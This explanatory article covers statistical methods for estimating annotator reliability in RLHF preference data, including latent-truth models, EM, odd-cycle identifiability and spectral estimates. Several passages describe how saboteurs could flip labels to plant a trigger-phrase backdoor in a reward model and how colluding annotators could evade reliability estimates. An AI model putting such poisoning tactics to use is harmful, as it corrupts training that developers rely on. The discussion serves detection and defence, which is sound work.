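# Estimating the reliability of individual annotators from sparse preference labels

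## What does it mean to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers?

Companies that train language models pay people to compare the models' responses, and these people differ in skill, care and honesty. Annotator reliability estimation is the statistical problem of estimating how often each of them is right without an answer key. Epidemiologists worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s, with doctors who disagreed about patients. Researchers on crowdsourcing, which means giving small labelling jobs to many online workers, later adopted the same models for machine learning. The problem is harder with preference data because many datasets have only one or two labels per comparison and many annotators label few comparisons.

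A comparison consists of one prompt and two responses, and the annotator picks the better response. Developers mostly use these picks to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model), and it minimises

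−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

averaged over all comparisons. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly.

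That loss does not depend on who supplied the label. A reversed label swaps the two scores, which pushes the reward model in the wrong direction, and the push is stronger the more confidently the model already ranks the pair correctly. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but deliberate ones may not. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe attackers who choose which labels to flip to steer the trained model towards behaviour they want. For instance, an annotator could plant a backdoor by preferring the harmful response whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) raised that scenario in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though they thought its feasibility unclear at the time.

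Damage from bad labels may not show up in the standard check, which is the reward model's accuracy on pairs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of a preference dataset and found that the reward signal halved only once between a sixth and a third of the labels were bad. No single annotator in a large pool supplies a sixth of the labels, so this result is fairly reassuring about clumsy sabotage. But accuracy on pairs hardly changed over the same range, so a data collector who relies on it has a reason to look at the annotators as well.

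### The one-coin model and the agreement formula

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when a patient's true response is unavailable. Applied to preference labels, their latent-truth model treats the correct label of each comparison as unobserved and infers it together with the error rates.

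The simplest such model is the one-coin model. Suppose n annotators label m comparisons, and annotator i is right with the same probability p_i on every comparison, as though tossing one biased coin each time. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) rescales p_i to a reliability θ_i = 2p_i − 1. An annotator who is always right has θ_i = 1, one who is always wrong has θ_i = −1, and a spammer, whose labels are unrelated to the correct answer, has θ_i = 0.

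If we had an answer key, we could estimate θ_i by counting how often annotator i's labels match it. Without one, we need comparisons that two or more people labelled, because we can't judge an annotator's reliability from their labels alone. If the developer shuffles the two responses, the better one comes first half the time, so a perfect annotator, someone who always picks the worse response and someone clicking at random will all pick the first response half the time.

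Annotators i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) = (1 + θ_i θ_j)/2.

(Substituting p = (1 + θ)/2 and multiplying out confirms this.) Agreement is therefore the only evidence of reliability, and it is indirect because it depends only on the product of θ_i and θ_j. Two flawless annotators always agree, but so do two who are always wrong, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. If either annotator is a spammer, they agree half the time, however reliable the other is. Estimating individual scores from these products requires some assumption that the group is mostly honest.

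Suppose the honest annotators in a pool are each right on 75% of comparisons, so that θ = 0.5. Two of them agree on (1 + 0.25)/2 = 62.5% of the comparisons they share. Suppose the pool also contains a spammer and a malicious annotator who judges as well as the honest annotators but always reports the opposite.

| Annotator | Right answers | Reliability θ | Agreement with an honest annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
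| Honest | 75% | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Spammer | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Inverter | 25% | −0.5 | 37.5% |

The inverter has θ = −0.5 rather than −1 because reversing a fallible judgement gives the right answer a quarter of the time. A saboteur who knew every correct answer and always gave the wrong one would agree with honest annotators on only 25% of comparisons, and so would be easier to spot than the inverter.

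The honest annotator would score 50 percentage points higher than the inverter against an answer key, but scores only 25 points higher on agreement with honest colleagues, because the colleagues make mistakes too. In general, the gap between two annotators in agreement with a partner of reliability θ_j is their answer-key gap multiplied by θ_j.

The honest annotators in the running example agree at a rate near the bottom of the range developers report. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. By the formula, two equally good annotators who agree on 77% of comparisons are each right about 87% of the time. So a real project may have more accurate annotators than the running example, though probably not much more accurate on hard prompts.

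### Confusion matrices, and what both models assume

Dawid and Skene's own model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of reporting each label for each possible correct label. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) treats the one-coin model as the special case in which all the diagonal entries are equal and all the off-diagonal entries are equal. With two possible labels, the full matrix has two free numbers, enough to describe someone who favours whichever response comes first. It has six if annotators can also declare a tie. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this three-label version to preference comparisons, where it can represent a person who avoids choosing either response.

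Estimating each annotator's error rates separately for each category can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. Only 20% of items belong in category 1, and the first two annotators wrongly assign 40% and 30% of category 2 items to it. The third annotator is more accurate. The probability that the majority is right is 11%. However, every extra number per annotator has to be estimated from the same few labels, so the one-coin model remains the natural choice for sparse data.

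Both versions assume, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out, that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent of one another given the correct label. Either assumption can fail with preference data.

Annotators' errors are not independent when they share a bias. If many annotators prefer evasive or long answers, they will agree on wrong picks, and so agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. A latent-truth model will treat the extra agreement as evidence of reliability and rate a careful annotator without the bias as less reliable than the rest.

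The assumption that annotators behave consistently fails for the attacker a collector should fear most. Such an attacker might judge honestly except on the one comparison in ten that contains a trigger phrase, where they reverse their judgment. They would be right 70% of the time overall, with an average θ of 0.4. They would agree with honest annotators on 60% of shared comparisons, against the usual 62.5%, just as a slightly careless annotator would.

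The models also assume that each comparison has a correct answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts this assumption for responses that clearly differ in quality but disputes it for value-laden questions, where people may have no stable preference to report.

### One round of expectation-maximization

Knowing either the correct labels or the annotators' reliabilities would make it easy to estimate the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess about one, uses it to estimate the other, and keeps alternating between them. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to fit their model.

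In the one-coin version, the E-step uses the current accuracies to compute, for each comparison, the probability that response A is better. The odds are even before any labels arrive. A vote for A from annotator i multiplies the odds of A by p_i/(1 − p_i), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this is a weighted vote in which annotator i has weight ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)). Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule does better when the reliabilities are known. A spammer gets weight zero, and an inverter gets a negative weight, so an inverter's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

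The M-step then re-estimates each annotator's accuracy as the average probability, over the comparisons that person labelled, that the person's label was correct.

Suppose four annotators, Ines, Jonas, Karim and Lena, label six comparisons, and EM starts with each annotator's accuracy set to 75%. Each vote then has 3 to 1 odds of being right.

| Comparison | Ines | Jonas | Karim | Lena | Probability of A, first E-step | Probability of A, second E-step |
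| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | A | B | B | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 6 | B | A | B | B | 0.10 | 0.09 |

On comparison 1, three votes for A and one for B give odds of 27 to 3, or 9 to 1, so A has a 0.90 probability of being correct. Comparison 3 is a tie, so each option gets 0.50. In the first M-step, each annotator's new accuracy is the average probability that their labels are correct. Lena's labels have probabilities 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.99, 0.10 and 0.90, so her accuracy falls from 75% to 45%. Jonas, who was outvoted once, drops to 71%. Ines and Karim both rise to 85%.

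The second E-step uses the new accuracies. Lena's vote now counts slightly against whichever option she picks, which breaks the tie on comparison 3 in favour of A and makes the unanimous verdict on comparison 4 a little less certain.

Each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels or leaves it unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues warn that EM can settle on a local optimum, so the answer depends on the starting guess. In the small table, if everyone starts at 25% instead of 75%, EM arrives at the mirror image of every result, with Lena as the best of the four. These results fit the data equally well. If the run from 75% continues, Ines's estimated accuracy climbs towards 100% while Karim's ends at 83%, even though they disagreed only on the tied comparison, which was decided by Lena's low estimated accuracy.

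Six labels are too few to show that an annotator is infallible or malicious. Even when labels are graded against an answer key, an honest annotator who is right 75% of the time will get three or fewer out of six right about 17% of the time. If an annotator gets 80 of 100 graded comparisons right, the 95% interval for their accuracy still runs from roughly 72% to 88%, and agreement statistics are less precise than that.

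### Recovering labels and judging people

Estimates of reliability serve two easily confused purposes, which are to recover the correct labels and to decide whether a particular annotator is malicious.

The number of labels per comparison, ℓ, matters most for recovering labels. In the running example, a majority vote of three honest annotators is right on 84% of comparisons and a vote of five on about 90%, without any reliability estimates. One bad annotator has little effect. If one inverter joins 99 honest annotators and everyone labels equally many comparisons, the average accuracy of the raw labels falls from 75% to 74.5%. Weighting the votes by rough reliability scores may still improve the result, since errors in the weights matter only on comparisons where the vote is close.

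The evidence about one annotator comes only from that person's own r labels, and only from those on comparisons that somebody else also labelled. Hiring a thousand more annotators adds almost no evidence about that person unless the new annotators label the same comparisons. Errors are also more serious when judging a person than when weighting their labels, because a slightly wrong weight does little harm to a dataset, while a false accusation can lead to someone losing their job.

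Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference. They estimated reliabilities for the 227 annotators of MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with several labels each, and used the scores both to infer the preferred responses and to weight the training examples. The scores were of some use for training. With DPO, this method raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, although a second model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some annotators scored below 0.4, against an average of 0.646, and a data collector looking for saboteurs would have started with them. But the researchers found that most of these annotators had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

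## What can be learned when each comparison has only one or two labels?

More labels would make scores more stable for the MultiPref annotators who labelled only a few comparisons. But even unlimited data of the same kind can't determine annotators' reliabilities if two different sets of reliabilities would produce the same distribution of data. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Whether reliabilities are identifiable depends on how many people label each comparison and which annotators label the same comparisons.

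### One label per comparison

If the developer shuffles the responses, annotators of every kind pick A half the time, as noted earlier. For an annotator with reliability θ, the probability is

½ × (1 + θ)/2 + ½ × (1 − θ)/2 = ½.

The reliability cancels out, so each label is equally likely to go either way. Labels on different comparisons are also independent, since each comes from a separate shuffle and a separate judgement. Every possible set of m labels therefore has probability 1/2^m, whether the annotators are all perfect or all malicious. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2018) note in passing in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* that nobody can estimate skills if only one worker labels each task.

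EM will still produce a score for every annotator, but with one label per comparison, that score is just the starting guess. The E-step uses annotator i's starting value, p_i, as the probability that each of their labels is correct. The M-step averages this over the annotator's comparisons and gets p_i again. If the starting values were random, the scores would still look like a ranking of the annotators.

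Many datasets mix singly and doubly labelled comparisons. Each single label multiplies the likelihood by ½ whatever the reliabilities are, so it does not affect the estimates. If a developer has a million singly labelled comparisons and 5,000 doubly labelled ones, only the 5,000 provide evidence about the annotators' reliability.

The cancellation requires both options to be equally likely to be correct. If the first response were better in 80% of comparisons, an honest annotator who is right 75% of the time would pick it 65% of the time, and a malicious one who inverts those choices would pick it 35% of the time. Shuffling the order of the responses removes this difference. Single labels can still reveal a lazy annotator who always picks the first response, because this behavior violates the one-coin model and gives a long run of As that a fair coin would almost never produce. A malicious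 annotator doesn't produce such a pattern, so finding one from single labels requires other information, such as a prediction of which is better based on the responses' content.

### Two labels per comparison

When annotators i and j both label a comparison, the agreement formula gives their chance of agreeing. Shuffling makes the two ways of agreeing equally likely, and also the two ways of disagreeing. So the distribution of the whole dataset depends on the reliabilities only through the products θ_i θ_j for pairs of annotators who labeled a comparison in common. If two sets of reliabilities give the same products, no method can tell them apart.

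Suppose Ava and Ben share a very large number of comparisons, as do Ben and Cleo, but Ava and Cleo share none. Ava and Ben agree 62.5% of the time, which makes the product of their reliabilities 0.25. Ben and Cleo agree 37.5% of the time, which makes theirs −0.25. All of these reliabilities fit:

| θ for Ava, Ben, Cleo | Right answers | Agreement Ava and Cleo would have if they overlapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
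| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75%, 75%, 25% | 37.5% |
| 1, 0.25, −1 | 100%, 62.5%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.25, 1, −0.25 | 62.5%, 100%, 37.5% | 46.9% |

Any value of θ from 0.25 to 1 for Ben gives another solution. Cleo might know every answer and deliberately give the wrong one, or she might do slightly worse than guessing. In all of these solutions she opposes Ava and Ben, and her reliability has the same magnitude as Ava's. From a chain, we can therefore tell who opposes whom, but not how reliable anyone is.

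Now let Ava and Cleo share comparisons too, and suppose they agree on 37.5% of them, so that their product is −0.25. Multiplying Ava's two products and dividing by the product she isn't part of leaves only her own reliability, squared:

θ_Ava² = (0.25 × −0.25)/(−0.25) = 0.25.

Her reliability is 0.5 or −0.5, and the other two follow from hers. Only the first row of the table and its mirror image, (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), fit.

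Each comparison here has at most two labels. If three people had labelled the same comparisons, their labels would have formed all three pairs and completed the triangle. Under the one-coin model with shuffled responses, a third label adds only these pairs, because the probability of any pattern of labels on a comparison depends only on products of even numbers of reliabilities, which can be split into pairs.

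### The odd-cycle condition

Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, worked out exactly which patterns of overlap are good enough. Draw the overlap graph, with annotators as nodes and a link between any two who share an unlimited number of comparisons. If the graph is connected, the sizes of all the reliabilities are identifiable if and only if it contains an odd cycle, which is a closed loop through an odd number of annotators. A triangle is the smallest. (The theorem itself concerns recovering the correct labels as well as an ideal weighted vote would. It also assumes that the collector has no prior knowledge that narrows down the reliabilities. If everyone were known to be either always right or always wrong, for example, a chain would do.)

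The proof that an odd cycle is sufficient extends the triangle calculation. Write c_12 for the product θ_1 θ_2, and so on. Around a loop of five annotators, alternately multiplying and dividing gives

θ_1² = (c_12 × c_34 × c_51)/(c_23 × c_45).

Every reliability except the first appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. Dividing c_12 by the size of θ_1 then gives the size of θ_2, and the same step can be repeated along the links to reach everyone else in the graph.

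On an even cycle, the same procedure cancels θ_1 as well. Suppose Ava, Ben, Cleo and a fourth annotator, Dan, form a ring in which neighbours agree 62.5% of the time. All four might be right on 75% of comparisons. But Ava and Cleo could also be right every time while Ben and Dan are right only 62.5% of the time, because doubling θ for Ava and Cleo and halving it for Ben and Dan leaves the product for each pair of neighbours at 0.25. Any three of these products determine the fourth, so the fourth link can be used to check the model but adds no information about the sizes of the reliabilities. A link between Ava and Cleo would split the ring into two triangles and determine all four reliabilities.

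A graph without odd cycles is called bipartite. Its annotators fall into two groups, with links only between the groups. Multiplying all the reliabilities in one group by some factor and dividing those in the other by the same factor therefore doesn't change the data.

Suppose that in a two-stage review process, a regular annotator labels each comparison first, a reviewer labels it second, and the two agree 70% of the time. The regular annotators might be right on 75% of comparisons and the reviewers on 90%, or the other way round. However many comparisons they label, the collector can't tell from the data whether the reviewers are better judges than the people they review. The collector could still compare annotators within each group, so a regular annotator who inverts labels would stand out. To estimate the actual reliabilities, the collector would need to have some pairs of reviewers,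 or some pairs of regular annotators, label the same comparisons.

With unlimited labels on each link, n links can be enough to meet this condition for n annotators, since n − 1 can connect them and one more can close an odd cycle. A pool of 100 annotators has 4,950 possible pairs, and 100 of them could suffice. With real data, every agreement rate contains some error and these errors accumulate along a cycle, so many short cycles are much better than one long one. The error bound that Ma and colleagues prove for their own estimator grows as the graph gets closer to being bipartite, because it depends on an eigenvalue that is zero for bipartite graphs. For other connected graphs, they can guarantee only that this eigenvalue is at least 1/n³.

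### Why spammers don't count

A spammer's reliability is zero, so its product with any other annotator's reliability is also zero, and the calculation fails when that product is in the denominator. Links to spammers therefore can't help estimate anyone else's reliability. If one member of a ring of five is a spammer, the other four form a chain, and their reliabilities are no longer identifiable. Two groups connected only through a spammer are effectively separate.

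Bonald and Combes reach the corresponding condition for a pool in which every pair of annotators overlaps: at least three annotators must be informative, meaning that θ is not zero. They show that with only two, the probability of any pattern of labels depends on the reliabilities only through θ_1 θ_2, even if the whole pool labels every comparison. Suppose 48 people in a pool of 50 are spammers and the other two agree 62.5% of the time. Fifty labels per comparison would not be enough to tell whether those two are each right 75% of the time, or whether one is always right and the other is right 62.5% of the time.

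Malicious annotators count as informative. An annotator who inverts their labels, with θ = −0.5, is as useful for measuring other people as an honest annotator with θ = 0.5, because changing the sign of θ does not change the size of any product that includes it.

### Which side is honest?

Even if the graph is full of triangles, the labels don't determine the overall sign of the θs. If every θ changes sign and every correct answer is reversed, the probability of every label stays the same. EM could therefore rate Lena either the worst or the best of the four annotators, depending on its starting guess.

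Choosing between these mirror images requires an assumption. Bonald and Combes, like Ma and colleagues, assume that the reliabilities sum to more than zero. An analyst can then start by calling one annotator honest, use the sign of each product to assign sides to everyone reachable through links, and reverse all the signs if the total is negative.

A wrong assumption can cause nearly every comparison to be mislabelled. In a simulation with 300 comparisons, Ma and colleagues drew annotators' reliabilities from several distributions. When most were positive, their method mislabelled 0.4% of comparisons, almost as few as a weighted vote based on the true reliabilities. When most were negative, the weighted vote mislabelled 3% but their method mislabelled 97%, because it correctly separated the annotators into two groups and then treated the wrong group as reliable.

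Sparse overlap can split the graph into components that share no comparisons, and then the odd-cycle condition and the assumption about signs have to hold in each component separately. Assuming that honest annotators outweigh malicious ones seems safe in a large pool, but the assumption can fail in a small component. Suppose a pool contains 97 honest annotators and three inverters, and the inverters share comparisons only with each other and with two of the honest annotators, who share none with the rest of the pool. The reliabilities in that component sum to −0.5, which violates the assumption. The inverters agree with each other on 62.5% of comparisons, as honest annotators would, so the procedure will identify them as honest and the two honest annotators as inverters.

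The other 95 annotators can't help, because they share no comparisons with this group. One of them could resolve the ambiguity by labelling enough of the same comparisons as any one member of the group. Random assignment makes such isolated groups less likely to have a malicious majority. But where annotators choose their own work, a few colluders could deliberately form such a group by labelling the same comparisons and avoiding most others.

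The sum also gives more weight to well-informed saboteurs. A saboteur who knows every answer has θ = −1 and outweighs two honest annotators who are right 70% of the time (θ = 0.4 each). In a component of these three, the saboteur would be rated perfect and the other two malicious. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, instead assume that more than half of the sources are better than random, which gives the right answer here. Their assumption would fail with one excellent annotator and two who are slightly worse than guessing, while the sum would succeed. For finding saboteurs, the majority assumption seems safer, since a collector usually has a better idea of how many people might be malicious than of how skilled they would be.

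### Annotators who copy each other

All of these results require errors to be independent given the correct label. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops that assumption for panels of language models and allows their errors to be related in any way, because the models share training data. Without the assumption, the usual method cannot determine unique error rates, and the data only narrow them to a range.

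Colluding annotators can exploit this. Suppose three honest annotators and two inverters all overlap equally, and the inverters copy each other's labels. The inverters then agree on 100% of their shared comparisons instead of 62.5%, so their product is 1 rather than 0.25. No set of reliabilities fits all ten products exactly. The least-squares fit gives reliabilities with magnitudes of about 0.98 for each colluder and 0.31 for each honest annotator, with opposite signs for the two groups. Since 2 × 0.98 is greater than 3 × 0.31, requiring a positive sum makes the colluders look nearly perfect and the honest majority look malicious. The true reliabilities do have a positive sum, but copying inflated the colluders' estimates.

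Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, allow some annotators to be corrupt, meaning they can behave in any way, and try to recover the reliabilities of the rest. Each partner of an annotator implies a value for that annotator's reliability. The algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest of these values, averages the others and repeats. Suppose the agreement rates are known exactly and no annotator has more than F corrupt partners. The algorithm then succeeds if and only if the overlap graph is "2F + 1-robust", which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with 2F + 1 or more links to nodes outside that group.

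Every annotator therefore needs at least 2F + 1 partners, which means three to tolerate one corrupt partner and five to tolerate two. Each honest annotator in the group of five has only four partners, two of them corrupt, which is one too few. Protection against collusion thus requires much more overlap than one odd cycle, and the extra links have to be spread across the whole pool.

### What full confusion matrices require

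Moving from the one-coin model to full confusion matrices is easy when there are two possible labels and the developer shuffles the responses. Jaffe and colleagues describe each source by two numbers, the chance of reporting A when A is correct and the chance of reporting B when B is correct. With shuffled responses, an annotator's overall rate of picking A gives the difference between the two, which can be measured from comparisons with only one label. Estimating their sum requires comparisons labeled by two annotators. The covariance between two annotators' labels is again a product with one factor for each person, equal to the sum of that person's two chances minus 1, so the odd-cycle argument still applies. For example, someone who picks A 60% of the time and has a factor of 0.5 is right on 85% of comparisons where A is better and 65% of those where B is better.

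This works because the shuffle fixes how often each label is correct. Suppose a collector who suspects a bias about length recodes the labels as "longer" and "shorter". How often the longer response is better is unknown, so pairs of labels are no longer enough to determine the annotators' reliability. For example, a group of annotators might choose the longer response half the time and agree with one another on 62.5% of comparisons. They might be unbiased, with the longer response better half the time and the annotators right on 75% of comparisons whichever response is better. Or they might be strongly biased against length, with the longer response better 80% of the time and the annotators choosing it in only 62.5% of those cases and never when the shorter one is better. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the way three annotators' labels vary together shows which case holds, but that requires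 comparisons with three labels.

Ties make the problem harder because a confusion matrix for three labels has six free parameters. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler model with one accuracy for each correct label and errors spread evenly over the other two. This model fits preference data poorly, since an annotator who misses that A is better will probably call a tie more often than pick B. Earlier methods for estimating the full matrix relied on the joint labels of three annotators, which a dataset with two labels per comparison doesn't contain.

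Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, showed that pairs can be enough under an extra condition. Let R_ij be the table of how often annotators i and j give each combination of labels, C_i the confusion matrix of annotator i, and D a diagonal matrix of how often each label is correct. Independence of errors gives

R_ij = C_i D C_jᵀ.

In general, many different confusion matrices produce the same tables. The extra condition is that, for each label, at least one of annotator i's partners is a specialist who uses that label almost only when it is correct.

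Suppose Ben declares a tie only when the responses really are tied. He may miss many ties, but the ones he declares are a sample of true ties, so Ava's labels on those comparisons show how she treats ties in general, which is one column of her confusion matrix. The collector doesn't need to know that Ben is a specialist. Among all the comparisons that a partner gave a particular label, the frequencies of Ava's labels are a weighted average of her columns. The columns are therefore the most extreme frequencies that can occur, and the algorithm searches for those extremes. One excellent annotator who overlaps with everybody could serve as the specialist for all three labels.

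Ibrahim and colleagues tested the approach on machine classifiers that each labelled a random 20% of the items. On a dataset with four classes, their more accurate algorithm mislabelled 13% of items, compared with 44% for EM started from statistics on triples and 20% for majority voting. On another dataset, their algorithm and EM were nearly equal, at 5.9% and 6.2%. These figures measure errors in the recovered labels, which can be accurate even when the estimated confusion matrices are not.

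Preference annotators may not meet the condition. An honest annotator who is right 75% of the time wrongly uses label A for a quarter of the comparisons where B is better, which is far from specialist behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues also prove a version that allows less perfect specialists, but it needs two separate groups of annotators that each cover every label. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, considered this restrictive and reduced it to one set of specialists anywhere in the pool. In both papers the matrices are identifiable only up to a common reordering of their columns. Three labels allow six orders, and choosing the right one again requires assuming that most annotators are usually right.

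The weaker condition has a price. The method of Ibrahim and Fu needs a table for every pair of annotators, including those who never shared a comparison, and even a table for each annotator paired with themselves. They fill these gaps with two designated annotators, k and l, who overlap with each other and with everyone else:

R_ij = R_il R_kl⁻¹ R_kj.

In the one-coin model this becomes θ_i θ_j = (θ_i θ_l)(θ_k θ_j)/(θ_k θ_l). Setting j equal to i gives the calculation used to find Ava's reliability from her overlaps with Ben and Cleo. A collector who controls the assignments could therefore put every annotator in a triangle by having two trusted people each label some of everyone's comparisons, as long as those two also label some comparisons together.

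## How do spectral methods turn sparse agreements into a first estimate?

If agreement rates were exact, we could calculate the reliabilities by multiplying and dividing around an odd cycle. But real rates are estimated from a limited number of shared comparisons, and their errors carry over into any answer calculated from a single cycle. EM handles these errors better because it fits all the labels at once, but it needs a starting guess and can converge to a wrong answer if that guess is poor. Spectral methods compute the starting guess directly from the agreement rates.

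### Where EM starts

EM fails from some starting points. If every annotator starts at 50% accuracy, every vote has zero weight, so the E-step leaves each comparison at even odds and the M-step gives everyone 50% again. An annotator who starts at exactly 100% has infinite weight, so EM treats all of that person's labels as correct and keeps the score at 100%, however often other people disagree.

EM usually starts from vote shares. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) sets the initial probability of each label to the share of annotators who chose it, and EM should do well as long as these probabilities aren't far from the truth.

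Twenty labels on a comparison usually give a good first guess. Two labels can only agree or split, so the label an annotator chose starts with a probability of either 1 or ½. The first M-step then gives annotator i an accuracy of

p_i = (1 + a_i)/2,

where a_i is the rate at which i agrees with other people. Nobody can score below 50% on this formula, not even someone who disagrees with everyone. In a large pool of honest annotators who are right 75% of the time, an inverter agrees with the others on 37.5% of comparisons and so begins at 69%, against 81% for the honest annotators. Given unlimited overlap, later rounds put this right. The inverter's score falls to 55%, then to 46%, and eventually to the true 25%. But an analyst who stopped after a round or two would see a mediocre annotator instead of a malicious one.

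EM can also perform poorly when many annotators are malicious. In *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (2013), Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues simulated 100 annotators labelling 1,000 items. A third had θ = 0.8, a malicious third had θ = −0.8, and the rest guessed. Majority voting mislabelled nearly half the items. EM also made large errors when even the busiest annotators labelled few items, but was competitive when they labelled more. Without the malicious third, EM did slightly better than the spectral methods.

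### Agreement as a matrix of rank one

Let C_ij be the number of comparisons on which annotators i and j agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by their pair overlap N_ij. It runs from −1 to 1, and by the agreement formula its expected value is θ_i θ_j. For three honest annotators with θ = 0.5, a spammer and an inverter, the expected values form this table:

| | Honest 1 | Honest 2 | Honest 3 | Spammer | Inverter |
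| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Honest 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Honest 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Spammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverter | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Every row is a multiple of the list of reliabilities, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A matrix with this property has rank one.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Multiplying this matrix by the list of reliabilities gives θ_i × (θ_1² + … + θ_n²) in position i, so the reliabilities are an eigenvector with eigenvalue θ_1² + … + θ_n², which is 1 in this example. All the other eigenvalues are zero. Software normally returns this eigenvector scaled to length 1, and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives θ for every annotator, except that all the signs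 may be flipped together.

A simple way to find the leading eigenvector is to start with equal scores and update them repeatedly. Each annotator's new score is the sum of their C_ij values, each multiplied by the other annotator's current score. Agreeing with someone who has a high score raises an annotator's own score, and agreeing with someone who has a negative score lowers it. In the example, one update from equal scores of 1 gives exactly 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Real tables contain noise, so the other eigenvalues aren't zero and the scores take more updates to settle. The leading eigenvector is still a good estimate if its eigenvalue is well above the ones that noise produces.

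The data don't contain the diagonal entries. Each should be θ_i², but an annotator always agrees with themselves, so the measured value would be 1. In the example, the estimated size of θ for the honest annotators and the inverter is 0.66 with ones on the diagonal and 0.43 with zeros. An analyst can start from zeros, put the squares of the estimates on the diagonal and recompute, which gives 0.48 and then 0.50. With full confusion matrices, each diagonal entry becomes a small block of unknown numbers. Jain and Oh (2013), in *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, fit a low-rank matrix to the entries outside these blocks and use it to fill in the blocks. They prove that this recovers the blocks without error if the other entries are exact.

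### When some people label far more than others

Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, developed a method to identify abusive comments on websites from readers' votes. Applied to preference labels, the method uses a table with a row and a column for each comparison rather than each annotator. It codes a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. For each pair of comparisons, it multiplies each annotator's two votes together and adds up the products. If y_s and y_t are the correct labels, annotator i contributes θ_i² y_s y_t on average, so the leading eigenvector gives the correct labels up to an overall sign. Choosing the sign requires only one annotator known to be right more than half the time. The method then scores each annotator by how often their votes match those labels.

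Because θ appears in the table only as θ², Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a malicious annotator who behaves consistently damages the recovered labels most by guessing at random, not by inverting answers.

Their analysis assumes that each annotator labels a random selection of items. Without that, the method can go badly wrong on sparse data. For example, 100 honest annotators might each label 100 comparisons, with two labels per comparison, while one more person labels 1,000 comparisons that nobody else labels. Every annotator agrees perfectly with themselves, so the busy annotator's labels alone produce an eigenvalue of 1,000. The other 100 people produce an expected eigenvalue of 125, of which 100 comes from self-agreement and 25 from agreement with each other. The leading eigenvector therefore consists of the busy annotator's labels, with zeros for the other 5,000 comparisons, and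 measuring the busy annotator against it gives perfect accuracy.

Dalvi and colleagues designed their method for pools in which people choose what to label and how much. They divide each entry in the table of annotators by the pair's overlap, which gives C_ij, and enter a zero for pairs that share no items. An annotator with few partners then has a row of mostly zeros and would receive a low score for that reason alone. To correct this, they make a second table with a 1 for every pair that overlaps and a 0 for every pair that doesn't, and divide the leading eigenvector of the first table by that of the second. If everyone has θ = 0.5, the first table is 0.25 times the second apart from the diagonal, so the number of partners cancels and everyone gets the same score.

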